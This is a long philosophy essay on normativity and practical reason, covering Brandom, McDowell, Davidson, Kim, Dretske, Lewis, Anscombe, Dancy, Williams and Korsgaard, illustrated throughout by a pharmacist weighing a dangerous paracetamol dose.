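Brandom finds the idea of commitment in Kant. He takes Kant to have seen that judging differs from what animals do because we are responsible for our judgments, not because of a special mental ingredient. Brandom calls this a "task responsibility", a commitment to do something, because a person who judges has to fit the new judgment together with everything else she accepts. *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity* explains that a concept must therefore determine what else she commits herself to, what would entitle her to the judgment, and what is incompatible with it and must be given up. The pharmacist who accepts that the child weighs 20 kg can't simply add this to her belief that 3,000 mg is safe for the child.

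This fits what Kant says about the unity of thought. It fits his ethics less well, because Brandom adds that norms bind us only if we acknowledge them. Kant says that we give ourselves the moral law, but also that it forces itself on us, and he doesn't think anyone can escape it by refusing to acknowledge it.

Brandom sees a difficulty in the idea of binding oneself. If I decide both that I am bound and what I am bound to do, then whatever seems right to me will be right, and I haven't bound myself to anything. Hegel, as Brandom reads him, solves this problem by leaving only the first decision to me. I can decide whether to say that a coin is copper, but not whether saying so commits me to its conducting electricity, and other people can hold me to that commitment.

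Statuses of this sort depend on mutual recognition. Brandom illustrates this with the status of being a good chess player. I can't become one just by thinking I am, but I have a say in whose opinion counts. If I respect only grandmasters, I will have trouble earning their respect, whereas if I respect anyone who knows how the pieces move, I can earn it easily but it won't be worth much. Hegel's master is worse off, because he wants recognition from a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. Fichte's summons already required each party to treat the other as free, and Hegel, as Brandom reads him, extends this requirement to every commitment a person can have.

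### Whether everyone could be wrong

Paracetamol had been on sale in Britain for about ten years before doctors reported, in 1966, that overdoses could destroy the liver. In 1960, probably no one would have challenged a pharmacist who said the drug couldn't harm the liver. If being right is a status that a community confers, the pharmacist was right at the time.

Brandom denies that the community has this power. He rejects what he calls I–we accounts, in which the individual answers to the group and the group answers to nobody. His own I–thou account includes only particular people who keep score on each other. He defends it against the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in *Facts norms and normative facts* (2000). Each person has to distinguish what another takes to be correct from what is correct, and can apply this distinction to any number of people at once, so we can say today that the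 pharmacists of 1960 were all mistaken, even though they were entitled to their belief.

He also argues that being correct can't *mean* being accepted. We can compare the claim that this dose would harm the child with the claim that people are entitled to say it would. A speaker entitled to make one claim is usually entitled to make the other, but the two claims rule out different things. If there had never been any speakers, nobody could have been entitled to say anything, though the drug might still have been harmful.

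The argument works, and it puts Brandom on Frege's side against those who equated truth with agreement. It is harder to apply to the status of being a reason-giver. Courts in the American slave states did not let enslaved people testify against white people. If people become answerable speakers by being recognised, it seems that those the courts refused to hear lost that status in court, and that the courts made no mistake about them. Brandom could reply that the slaveholders did recognise them in practice, since they gave them orders, relied on their reports and punished them for lying. That is a fair reply, but suppose the slaveholders had been more consistent and had never asked anyone they enslaved a question. Those people would still have had reasons to give, as they showed whenever they talked to each other. Similarly, a prisoner doesn't stop having reasons when everybody stops listening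 to her. The status seems to depend on being *able* to take part, whether or not anyone allows it.

### Rosen's circle

Rosen (1997), in *Who makes the rules around here?*, raises a more general difficulty about the attitudes from which Brandom builds norms, such as treating someone's entry into the hut as wrong.

If treating an entry as wrong means only being disposed to beat the person who entered, Kripke's objections to dispositions apply here too. So it seems that an entry is wrong only if the others are *right* to treat it as wrong. But then Brandom has used correctness to explain correctness. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* reports Rosen's comparison with the claim that a painting is an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. That claim is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer.

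Brandom accepts part of this. He says in *Making It Explicit* that there are norms all the way down, and he doesn't claim to translate them into non-normative vocabulary. He adds that a theorist who describes a community as having norms also adopts an attitude towards its members. She treats some of their performances as correct, much as they do themselves, rather than reporting another fact about their dispositions. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, defends Brandom along similar lines and argues that the account can use normative terms without being viciously circular.

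This defence has some merit. A beginner can learn something from an explanation of castling, even though we can't give one without saying what players may and may not do. But anyone who accepts the defence must give up the idea that recognition produces norms from something non-normative. The comparison with Vermeer also suggests that Brandom has the order of explanation wrong in some cases. An attribution to Vermeer is correct because he painted the picture. Similarly, people are right to hold the doctor to 300 mg because of what a larger dose might do to the child.

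Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom is wrong to compare commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, and that it is doubtful whether commitment is a normative notion at all. The telephone call gives some support to the first point. After the challenge, the doctor is committed to 3,000 mg without being entitled to it, whereas on the usual understanding anyone who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. But people blame a speaker who won't stand by his claim or withdraw it, which is hard to explain unless he has failed to do something he ought to have done.

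### Reasons that are there anyway

McDowell, Brandom's longtime colleague in Pittsburgh, agrees with Sellars that knowing is a standing in the space of reasons. But in *Mind and World* (1994) he denies that recognition by others creates those reasons. His model is Aristotle's account of moral education. A child who grows up among decent people learns to notice that a friend is embarrassed and that this is a reason to change the subject. The reason exists whether or not she has been brought up to notice it. McDowell calls the resulting habits of thought and action *second nature*, and he holds that people become responsive to reasons in general in this way, largely by learning a language.

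McDowell says that it is natural for human beings to grow up, and that growing up includes learning to respond to reasons. He wants to avoid two other pictures of reason. Some naturalists allow into nature only what the natural sciences describe, and then either reduce reasons to something else or do without them. Some Platonists put reasons in a realm unconnected to human life, which makes our ability to grasp them look like magic.

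McDowell and Brandom also disagree about perception. When the careful pharmacist reads 20 kg on the scale, Brandom explains her reading by her reliable disposition to respond to the scale and the standing that she and others give the response. McDowell thinks that what she sees can itself give her a reason. He fears that otherwise nothing outside thought would constrain it, and people would exchange claims and challenges without any check from the world.

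On McDowell's view, the reason not to give a child a huge dose existed in 1956, although nobody had learned to see all of it. The silenced prisoner also keeps her reasons. His account therefore handles both cases more simply than Brandom's. But a slaveholder's son also had a careful upbringing, which taught him to see reasons for obedience where there were none. He would need a way to tell whether his upbringing had shown him real reasons or misled him. McDowell says that we can only examine our outlook from within, one part at a time, like sailors repairing their ship at sea. This is probably all that anyone can do. It explains how the son might find a mistake but not why the reasons are there, and McDowell thinks it is confused to ask for an explanation that would satisfy someone who stands outside all of them.

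The two accounts may answer different questions. Brandom explains well what a person commits herself to when she makes a claim and how she can lose her right to it. But he needs something like McDowell's reasons if scorekeepers' judgments are to be correct or incorrect.

### A parrot that reasons

Experiments with young children and a parrot cast some doubt on the sharp line that both philosophers draw around adult speakers. Mody and Carey (2016) tested young children with four cups in two pairs. They hid one sticker in each pair and then showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair was then certain to hold a sticker, while each cup in the untouched pair had only an even chance. Children tended to choose the certain cup from the age of three, but not at two and a half. In 2019, Irene Pepperberg and her colleagues reported giving a version of the test, with nuts, to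 a grey parrot named Griffin, who chose the certain cup nearly every time.

Griffin does more than Brandom's parrot. He seems to infer one fact from another, although he might find the right cup without reasoning anything like "not this one, so that one". Brandom could reply that Griffin isn't answerable to anyone, since no one can ask him to defend his choice and he doesn't object when another bird chooses badly. But then inferring and being answerable are separate abilities, and an animal may have one to some degree without the other. Language models also raise the question of whether something can infer without being answerable, and on a far larger scale.

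Infants are a different case, because adults treat them as speakers before they are. A mother asks her baby whether he is hungry and takes his cry as a yes. On Brandom's account, she credits him with commitments he can't yet undertake, and he comes to undertake them partly because she treats him this way. Nobody could name the day he starts, so sapience more plausibly develops by degrees than all at once.

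### Persons and things

If only sapient beings can be answerable, one might conclude that only they matter for their own sake. Kant comes close to saying so in the *Groundwork* (4:428). He writes that beings without reason have "only a relative value as means", and so we call them things. Rational beings are persons, and nobody may use them merely as means. In his lectures on ethics, he considers a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. In Kant's view, the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages his own capacity for kindness, which he needs in dealing with people.

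Infants can't reason yet, but Kant calls a newborn child a person and says its parents owe it care because they brought it into the world without its consent. This looks arbitrary if standing depends on what a being can do now. Christine Korsgaard, who defends much of Kant's ethics, replies in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that an infant is a rational creature at an early stage of its life, and that moral standing belongs to the creature rather than to the stage.

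However, she rejects Kant's conclusion about animals, arguing from his own premises. When I go to some trouble to get food or avoid pain, I treat my own good as worth pursuing, and I expect others to respect it. Food and freedom from pain are good for me because I am a creature that can fare well or badly, not because I am rational. A dog is such a creature too, so if I claim that my good matters for that reason, I have to grant that the dog's good matters as well.

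Korsgaard can still give reason a special role. Only rational beings can make moral laws together and hold each other to them, so only they can have duties. She calls such beings ends in themselves in an active sense, and distinguishes this from the passive sense, in which a being has a good that others must take into account. Kant's argument doesn't show that a being has to make the laws to be protected by them.

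A Kantian could object to the first step that what I respect in my own pursuit of food may be my choice, and a dog doesn't choose in the relevant sense. But this gets ordinary cases wrong. People with a broken leg want others to care about the pain, not just about their decision to be rid of it. A Humean could object that my wanting something doesn't commit me to thinking that it matters to anyone else. This objection is more serious, but it counts equally against Kant's argument for respecting persons.

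The prescription example supports Korsgaard. A child who weighs 20 kg is probably about five, and she can't check a dose or defend a claim about one. The careful pharmacist refuses because the syrup may hurt her, and would have the same reason if she had never learned to speak. A vet who received a prescription for 3,000 mg of paracetamol for a 20 kg dog would have the same kind of reason to refuse, since that dose can damage a dog's liver too. The compliant pharmacist is at fault for filling the prescription, but neither the child nor the dog could be at fault in that way.

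## How a reason can be a cause

Suppose the clerk reads the prescription and sees that 3,000 mg is far too much for the child, but sends the customer away only because he dislikes him. He has the same reason to refuse as the careful pharmacist, and he refuses too, but only she refuses because of it. Most philosophers now think this connection between reason and action is causal.

Few philosophers in 1960 thought that a reason could be a cause. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein held that reasons make sense of actions, whereas causes only produce movements. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson did most to overturn that consensus. He did so in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

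### Having a reason and acting for it

In Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her own action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. He calls the attitude and the belief together her *primary reason*, so a reason, for him, is a state of the agent rather than the consideration she has in mind. The careful pharmacist wants to keep the child from harm and believes that refusing the prescription will do so.

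The well-informed clerk has two primary reasons for refusing. He wants to keep children from harm, and he knows that refusing will do that. He also wants to annoy the customer, and he knows that refusing will do that too. Either reason would make sense of his refusal, but he acts on only one. Davidson says we need to account for the "because" in "he refused because he wanted to annoy the customer". His account is that the desire to annoy the customer caused the refusal and the concern for children did not.

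The Wittgensteinians thought that a reason explains an action by showing where the action fits in a larger pattern. One of them, A. I. Melden, described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we know about the approaching turn and the rules of the road, we can see the movement as a signal. Davidson objected that this still doesn't tell us why the driver raised his arm. The driver might have known about the turn but been waving to a friend.

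Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but we can hardly describe a desire to turn on the light without mentioning turning on the light. Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal ones hold between events. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

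Others objected that causes require laws, and there is no law that clerks turn away people they dislike. Davidson agrees that there is no such law, but he doesn't think we need one. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in other terms, perhaps physical ones. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, though no law connects events by the pages they were reported on.

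People usually know their own reasons without collecting evidence, which would be surprising if they were making claims about causes. But they can be wrong. In Davidson's example, someone poisoning Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive they are acting on. This supports Davidson's view that reasons are causes, because there must be some fact for the poisoner to be mistaken about.

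Davidson later added that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. If the compliant pharmacist believes that, all things considered, he ought to refuse, then his wish to avoid a telephone call leads him to comply even though he judges it the weaker reason. Butler drew a similar distinction between the authority of a principle and its power.

### The climber who lets go

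In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of them. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They cause the loosening and could have been his reason for letting go, but he doesn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

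Some cases of causation by the wrong route are easier to deal with. In one that Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of causes must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning, and this man's reasoning did not include a stampede. The climber's case is harder because it goes wrong before his hand opens, and everything after that happens just as it would if he had let go on purpose.

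We might require that the climber first come to want, or intend, to loosen his hold. Davidson points out that we can then ask how the first want produced the second, and how the second loosened his hand. Suppose the climber decides to let go in a minute, and the decision so horrifies him that his hand slips at once. Some philosophers answer that an intention must cause the movement directly. But every intention works through many steps in the brain and muscles, so these philosophers have to explain why panic is the wrong kind of step.

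Christopher Peacocke's repair is more promising. He looks at whether the movement varies with what the agent intends. A climber who lets go on purpose can do it with one hand or both, and he will stop if his partner finds a foothold. A grip loosened by panic doesn't adjust in these ways. The careful pharmacist also passes this test, since she would have dispensed 300 mg if the prescription had called for it. Researchers run similar tests on language models. But Peacocke also considers a scientist who reads a patient's intentions from his brain and produces the matching movements in his body. Even if the movements match perfectly, it is doubtful that the patient is acting.

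Brewer says that in the climber's case "the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant". Suppose the climber had believed that letting go would kill them both. That belief might have unnerved him just as much, although it would have been a reason to hold on. So the fact that his actual thought favours letting go plays no part in causing his grip to loosen. To exclude the case, we have to say that an agent's attitudes must cause the action *because* they count in its favour. This requirement is close to Boghossian's taking condition, and it uses the notion of a reason in the account that was supposed to explain that notion.

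Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how a reason must cause an action for someone to be acting for that reason. His failure counts against anyone who hopes to define acting for a reason in purely causal terms, but not against the claim that reasons are causes. To see a tree, a man must be in a state that the tree caused in the right way. If a falling branch hit him and made him hallucinate a tree, the tree would have caused his state, but he would not be seeing it. Philosophers also have trouble saying what the right way is for seeing, but nobody concludes from this that trees play no part in causing us to see them.

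### How it could matter what a belief is about

The pharmacist's belief about the dose is presumably some state of her brain. Her brain cells respond to chemicals and electrical charges, so it is hard to see how the fact that the state is about paracetamol could affect them.

Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) reconciles three claims that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
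- If one event causes another, a strict law covers both.
- No strict laws predict or explain mental events as such.

He accepts the last claim because we can't credit people with beliefs one at a time. To work out what the pharmacist believes, we have to find her largely consistent and right, and physics has no comparable standard.

Suppose her noticing the error causes her hand to move. Some strict law covers the two events, and it can't be a law about noticing, so it must be a physical law. Her noticing therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson calls this view *anomalous monism*. It is monist because every mental event that causes or results from a physical one is physical, and anomalous because no strict law connects the mental descriptions with the physical ones. He quotes Kant at the beginning and end of the paper, but his two descriptions don't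 require anything outside time, as Kant's two standpoints do on some readings.

This allows her noticing to cause something, but it might do so only because of its physical features. Fred Dretske illustrates the worry in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sounds she sings have a meaning, but they would have broken the glass even if they had meant something else or nothing. Davidson later replied that events have their effects however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which feature of a cause produced its effect. But we can ask this about the soprano, and the answer is the pitch and loudness of her voice.

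Jaegwon Kim developed the worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Here is a version about the moment when the careful pharmacist puts the bottle back:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some state of her brain was sufficient for the movement of her hand.
2. Her believing that the dose is too high depends on that brain state but is not identical with it.
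3. An event that has one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two bullets strike a man's heart together.
4. The movement of her hand is not overdetermined in this way.
5. So her believing that the dose is too high did not cause her hand to move.

To avoid this conclusion for beliefs, Kim rejected the second premise. He thought that to have a belief is to be in whatever state plays a certain role, and that in any particular person this is a brain state. This preserves the belief's causal power, but makes it harder to say what two pharmacists with the same belief have in common if a different brain state plays the role in each.

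Stephen Yablo rejects the third premise instead. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but its being red still seems relevant, and it better explains why she pecked, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Similarly, the pharmacist would still have refused if a few of her brain cells had fired differently, as long as she believed the dose was too high. Kim could reply that this shows only what the movement depends on, not what brings it about. But if that reply works, it also seems to deny causal power to the triangle's redness and to most of the causes that biologists study, which is a good reason to side with Yablo.

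The triangle's redness is in front of the pigeon, but what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the believer's head, such as how she learned the word "paracetamol". A vending machine accepts a good forgery as readily as a real coin because it responds to size and weight, not to whether the coin came from the mint.

Dretske's answer distinguishes two kinds of cause. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The electrician's wiring of the thermostat is a *structuring cause*, which explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace rather than the lights. He thinks that a state's content matters as a structuring cause. For example, a young bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything that looks like one. Some state of the bird's brain registered the butterfly's appearance, and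 learning connected that state to avoidance because of what it registered. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now controls the bird's movements.

The pharmacist's teachers trained her in much the same way. By correcting her mistakes, they connected her recognition of an overdose to refusing because it was a recognition of an overdose. The cabinet's lock also responds to a state that indicates a large dose, but what the state indicates mattered only to the engineer who wired it, and the cabinet learned nothing. Dretske would therefore deny that the cabinet acts on what the state indicates, even though the engineer had a good reason for the design. On his view, a cabinet that learned from its own mistakes would be closer to the pharmacist.

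Dretske's account works better for habits than for new thoughts. If the pharmacist has never seen this dose prescribed for a child of this weight, no earlier lesson connected exactly this belief to a refusal. Dretske can say that she combines beliefs whose parts have such a history, but then he also has to explain how she combines them. He shows how the content of a thought can have causal power, but not what makes it a good reason, because training can connect a state to a movement whether or not the lesson is sound. If her teachers had taught her a mistaken dosing rule, the content of her beliefs would have shaped her conduct just as much.

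### Lewis and Anscombe

Suppose that physiologists could explain every step from the ink on the prescription to the pharmacist's refusal. Her reason might then seem to have played no part in causing it. In *Miracles*, C. S. Lewis (1947) turned this worry into an argument against naturalism, which he said would be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs". Naturalism is the view that nothing exists except nature, a single system in which each event happens because of others. If it is true, a person's thoughts are products of that system too. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) reports Lewis's rule that a thought isn't valid if irrational causes fully explain it. It would follow that no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

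Elizabeth Anscombe, a 28-year-old student of Wittgenstein's, replied to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. She agreed that naturalism in this sense was untenable, but thought his argument against it was bad. Lewis had called all natural causes irrational. Wishful thinking is an irrational cause, and we distrust beliefs that come from it because we know it often misleads people. A process in the brain is merely non-rational, and learning that one caused a belief gives us no reason to doubt it.

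Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list among Anscombe's criticisms that Lewis failed to distinguish types of "full" explanation. An explanation is full only relative to the question it answers. If someone asks why a pharmacist thinks a child's dose is too high, a physiologist may give a complete account of what happened in her brain. The pharmacist may also give a complete justification, from the child's weight and the dosing rule. Both answers begin with "because", but each is complete without the other.

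This defeats the 1947 argument. But Anscombe also said that if a man has good reasons, and they are genuinely *his* reasons, then his thought is rational whatever we say about its causes. The well-informed clerk has a good reason to refuse, but it isn't genuinely his reason for refusing. Anscombe denied that reasons are causes, so she needed another way to explain why it isn't his.

Lewis saw the gap, and for the 1960 edition he kept the first six paragraphs of the chapter and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. The new part of the chapter, now titled *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, begins with two senses of "because". Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, and he *must* be ill today because he hasn't got up yet. The lobster caused the illness, while his staying in bed is our ground for believing he is ill. "To be caused is not to be proved," Lewis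 writes. He then asks what grounds have to do with the actual occurrence of a belief. Davidson's paper asked the same question about action three years later.

Lewis answers that one thought leads to another when the thinker sees that the first supports the second, and that the support alone is not enough. If a thought caused everything that followed from it, we could never think "this is glass" without drawing every possible conclusion. This is a good account of inference, and a naturalist could accept it. But Lewis then argues that this kind of seeing can't be part of nature. Van Inwagen (2011), in *C. S. Lewis’s Argument against Naturalism*, takes Lewis to argue in the revised chapter that, if naturalism is true, none of our beliefs is based on reasoning. That argument is better than the original because it doesn't require anyone to doubt that people reason well.

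Causes can fully account for a belief that would not have arisen without its grounds, contrary to what Lewis suggests. The causes of the pharmacist's belief include the figure on the prescription and the reading on the scale, which are also her grounds. If the child had weighed 200 kg, the causes would have been different, and so would her belief.

Lewis compares knowing with hearing. A ringing in the ears isn't hearing if a bad cold fully explains it, and he thinks knowledge must likewise depend on the thing known. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) likens a theory of reasoning that leaves out this connection to the claim "I heard that everything we hear is produced by tinnitus." But the comparison supports the naturalist, because a complete physical explanation of how someone hears a bell starts with the bell, and we still accept that she heard it.

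It is harder to say how this applies to arithmetic, because the fact that 15 times 20 is 300 doesn't act on anyone's senses. Lewis could also object that the pharmacist has so far shown only that she responds well to scales and prescriptions. He holds that improving a response can never turn it into insight, just as better eyes would never have taught anyone what light is. He is right that a good response isn't yet an inference, as we saw in Brandom's example of the parrot. But people who study light also test their guesses and answer objections, and Lewis gives no good reason why evolved creatures could not learn to do this.

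Anscombe thought the new chapter was a real improvement. In 1981 she wrote that "we haven't yet an answer" to his question about how grounds are connected to the occurrence of a belief. According to Smilde, each later claimed to have won.

### Explaining a belief away

Lewis noticed that people often discredit an opinion by explaining what caused it, as in "You say that because you are a capitalist". Philosophers call this *genealogical debunking*. Marx traced moral ideas to class interests, Nietzsche traced them to the resentment of the weak, and Freud traced religious belief to a wish for a protective father.

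Stories like these can't show that a belief is false. A customer may be right that the careful pharmacist objects to the dose only because she fears an inquest, but 3,000 mg is still ten times too much. A genealogy can, however, take away someone's right to be confident. The slaveholder's son learned from people who profited from obedience and would have taught him to value it whether or not it was right. Once he knows this, his sense that obedience is obviously right no longer counts for much, and he needs some other reason to believe it. The pharmacist's genealogy, by contrast, supports her belief. She believes the dosing rule because she went to pharmacy school, and the school teaches it because of what doctors have learned about the drug.

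Many cases are less clear. The philosopher G. A. Cohen believed that some sentences are true by their meaning alone, and he noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to agree, while those who had studied at Harvard did not. Unlike someone who had merely absorbed the view, he could give arguments for it. But he suspected that he would have found the opposite arguments just as convincing if he had gone to Harvard. That should have made him less sure, though it didn't show which view was right.

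One of Brandom's examples in "Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity" is a judge whose decision we might explain by what he had for breakfast. Any judge's decision has causes of this kind, and a debunker may conclude that the law is only a record of them. Brandom answers that later judges select the precedents that make sense together and state the principle they take to have been at work in them, rather than just inheriting the decision. He draws on Hegel's remark about the saying that no man is a hero to his valet. Hegel thought this is because the valet, being a valet, sees only the hero's appetites, and not because the hero isn't a hero. Brandom recommends reading the past more generously.

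He is right that a ruling can be a good precedent even if the judge was hungry. But later judges can find a good principle in a ruling without showing that the principle moved the original judge. A generous reader could do the same for the clerk, whose refusal fits the dosing rule exactly. This would justify the refusal, but it would give the clerk credit he hasn't earned.

### Acting for a reason without causes

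In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe gives an account of reasons for acting that doesn't rely on causes. She says that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which is filling a house's water tank with water he knows is poisoned and will kill the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and if we ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is poisoning them. Each answer describes the same action more broadly.

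This is the best case for a non-causal account. The man poisons the household partly by moving his arm, so the poisoning isn't an earlier event that makes his arm move. Anscombe adds that he knows what he is doing without observing himself. She compares a shopper who has a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in what he did, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote. A causal explanation is like the detective's record in that it has to fit what happened but doesn't set a standard that the action could fail to meet.

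The well-informed clerk is a harder case for her. He knows that his refusal is part of keeping a dangerous drug from a child and also part of annoying a customer. She could say that what he would do next shows his purpose. If the customer sent a friend to collect the same prescription, the clerk might hand over the syrup, which would suggest that he had refused in order to annoy the customer. Davidson would answer that we find out about causes by asking what would happen in such cases. But what would have happened doesn't always depend on a causal link. If Socrates had not died, Xanthippe would not have become a widow, yet his death didn't *cause* her widowhood in the way that the hemlock caused his death. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by saying that it moved the person more strongly,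 and that his opponents can say this too. That weakens his claim to have the only account. But his opponents must then explain what it is for a reason to move someone more strongly, which is hard to do without mentioning causes.

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy objects that Davidson has misidentified the reason. When the careful pharmacist decides what to do, she thinks about the dose, not about her own beliefs. If her reason for acting were a state of her mind, it could never be the good reason for refusing, which is a fact about the dose. Dancy thinks that any theory must allow that people can act for the reasons that favour what they do. People ordinarily keep off a crumbling cliff because it is crumbling. A belief is someone's reason only in unusual cases, such as when a man keeps off the cliff because he believes that it is crumbling and knows that this belief will make him nervous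 enough to fall.

If the cliff is sound, however, its crumbling can't explain why the man keeps away. Dancy accepts that people can act for reasons that are false, and that we can explain an action by what the agent took to be the case. This seems to stretch the idea of explanation too far. It is simpler to say that the man's believing that the cliff is crumbling explains why he keeps away, while *what* he believes is his reason.

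Dancy's main point still holds, because the pharmacist's reason for refusing is that the dose is ten times too large. She can cite that fact to the doctor, who isn't interested in the state of her brain. Davidson can accept this as long as recognising the fact causes her to refuse. Recognising the same fact may not stop the well-informed clerk from filling the prescription if he likes the next customer.

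## Whether a reason must be able to move the agent who has it

The compliant pharmacist might refuse the prescription if he thought harder. But if nothing he cares about would ever lead him to do so, is the dose still a reason for *him* to refuse?

Internalists about reasons hold that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it could move him through sound deliberation. Externalists hold that some reasons need not meet this condition. The modern debate goes back to Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). According to *Practical reason*, a chapter on Williams, this paper has arguably drawn more responses than anything else he wrote.

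### A glass of petrol

Williams begins with a simple model, in which a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires. He then considers a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it is actually petrol. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, just as they would have if the bottle had contained gin. But it would be very odd to say he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams says the man only thinks he has one. A desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong about what would satisfy it.

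Williams agrees with the objectivists that people can have reasons they don't know about. So even for an internalist, a reason can have authority over someone who is not responding to it.

Williams also takes deliberation to include more than looking for means to one's ends. People deliberate when they work out how to fit their aims together, or decide what would count as an entertaining evening. Someone who vividly imagines an outcome may start or stop wanting it. Williams calls the motives from which a person deliberates that person's *subjective motivational set*, and he includes loyalties, emotional reactions and unselfish projects in it. If the compliant pharmacist has a daughter, picturing her in the child's place might lead him to refuse, in which case he would have had a reason to refuse all along.

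But deliberation might leave some people unmoved. A man who needs medicine may say he has no interest in his health. People may still tell him that he has a reason to take it, because they suspect that deep down he wants to be well. If he doesn't want to be well, and neither correcting his beliefs nor further thought would change this, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take it.

### Owen Wingrave and the army

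In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join the army, and standing by this even though they know that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that such claims are false or confused. We can set out his argument like this:

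1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to act, he must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. Nothing can explain a person's intentional action unless it motivates him.
3. Sound deliberation can give a person a new motive only by starting from motives he already has.
4. So a consideration is a reason for someone only if sound deliberation could lead him from his existing motives to acting on it.

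Hume argued that reason alone can't move anyone. Williams allows that reasoning can produce new motives, as long as it starts from motives the agent already has.

Owen might come to *believe* that the family tradition is a reason to enlist, and this belief might then move him. Williams accepts this but asks how the belief could be true. If his family's stirring speeches won Owen over, that wouldn't show that he had a reason to enlist before they spoke. The externalist needs Owen to acquire the motive by considering the matter correctly, but Owen has no existing motive to reason from. Williams says people may still call someone in this position selfish or cruel, but that it is "bluff" to suggest that he is irrational.

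Most readers will side with Owen, but an externalist can too, because family pride is a bad reason for anyone to become a soldier. The argument seems much less persuasive if the example concerns a child's liver instead of the family's honour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a difficulty in the usual reading of Williams's argument, concerning what it means to say that someone *could* act for a reason. Williams's conclusion requires that a person who has a reason could act for it with the motives he has now. An externalist has no reason to grant that at the start, though it is plausible that a rational or decent person in the same position could always act for the reason.

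On another reading, Williams avoids this difficulty by claiming that to call something a reason for a person is to say that it would explain his action if he deliberated soundly. An externalist can reply that a reason explains why an action is worth doing, not why anyone would do it. This reply fits ordinary talk better. When the careful pharmacist tells the doctor why nobody should give the child 3,000 mg, she isn't predicting what he or anybody else would do.

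### Korsgaard on failing to be moved

Christine Korsgaard accepts that reasons are connected to motives, but in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) she argues that this connection proves much less than Williams supposed. Reasons must be able to move people *insofar as they are rational*. Grief, rage or depression can stop someone from responding to a consideration that he fully understands.

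Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth and knows he will lose them unless he sees a dentist, but stays at home because he is afraid. Even Hume's followers would say he has a reason to go. Nobody infers from his staying at home that he has none, because the fault is in him and not in the reason.

Korsgaard thinks the same could be true of moral reasons. If reason requires everyone to follow certain principles regardless of what they want, as Kant believed, then every rational person must be able to act on those principles, and that capacity would be part of everyone's motivational set. So Williams can't rule out such principles by pointing to people who aren't moved by them. He would first have to show that reason contains no such principles.

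This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish that there are any such principles. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism*, a doctoral dissertation, concludes that rationalist accounts which start from this requirement fail to answer the Humean. Michael Smith, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tries to fill the gap by arguing that everyone would come to want the same things if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce objects that what people would end up wanting depends on the desires they start with. Joyce seems to be right, since it is hard to see why more information should make a miser and a philanthropist want the same things.

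Tying a person's reasons to what would move him if he were fully rational also raises a problem. In an example that Smith takes from Gary Watson, a man who has just lost at squash is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racquet if he went over to shake hands. That risk is a reason for him to stay where he is, but it wouldn't move a fully rational player, who wouldn't be so angry. Smith therefore considers what a fully rational version of the man would want him to do in his actual, angry state.

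The compliant pharmacist may have a reason of this kind. If he knows that he gives in to bad-tempered doctors, he has a reason to let a colleague handle their prescriptions, though a braver man would not need to. Smith's revision gives the right answer here, but it weakens the connection between reasons and causal power, because the reason now has to influence an imaginary adviser whom the pharmacist may never listen to.

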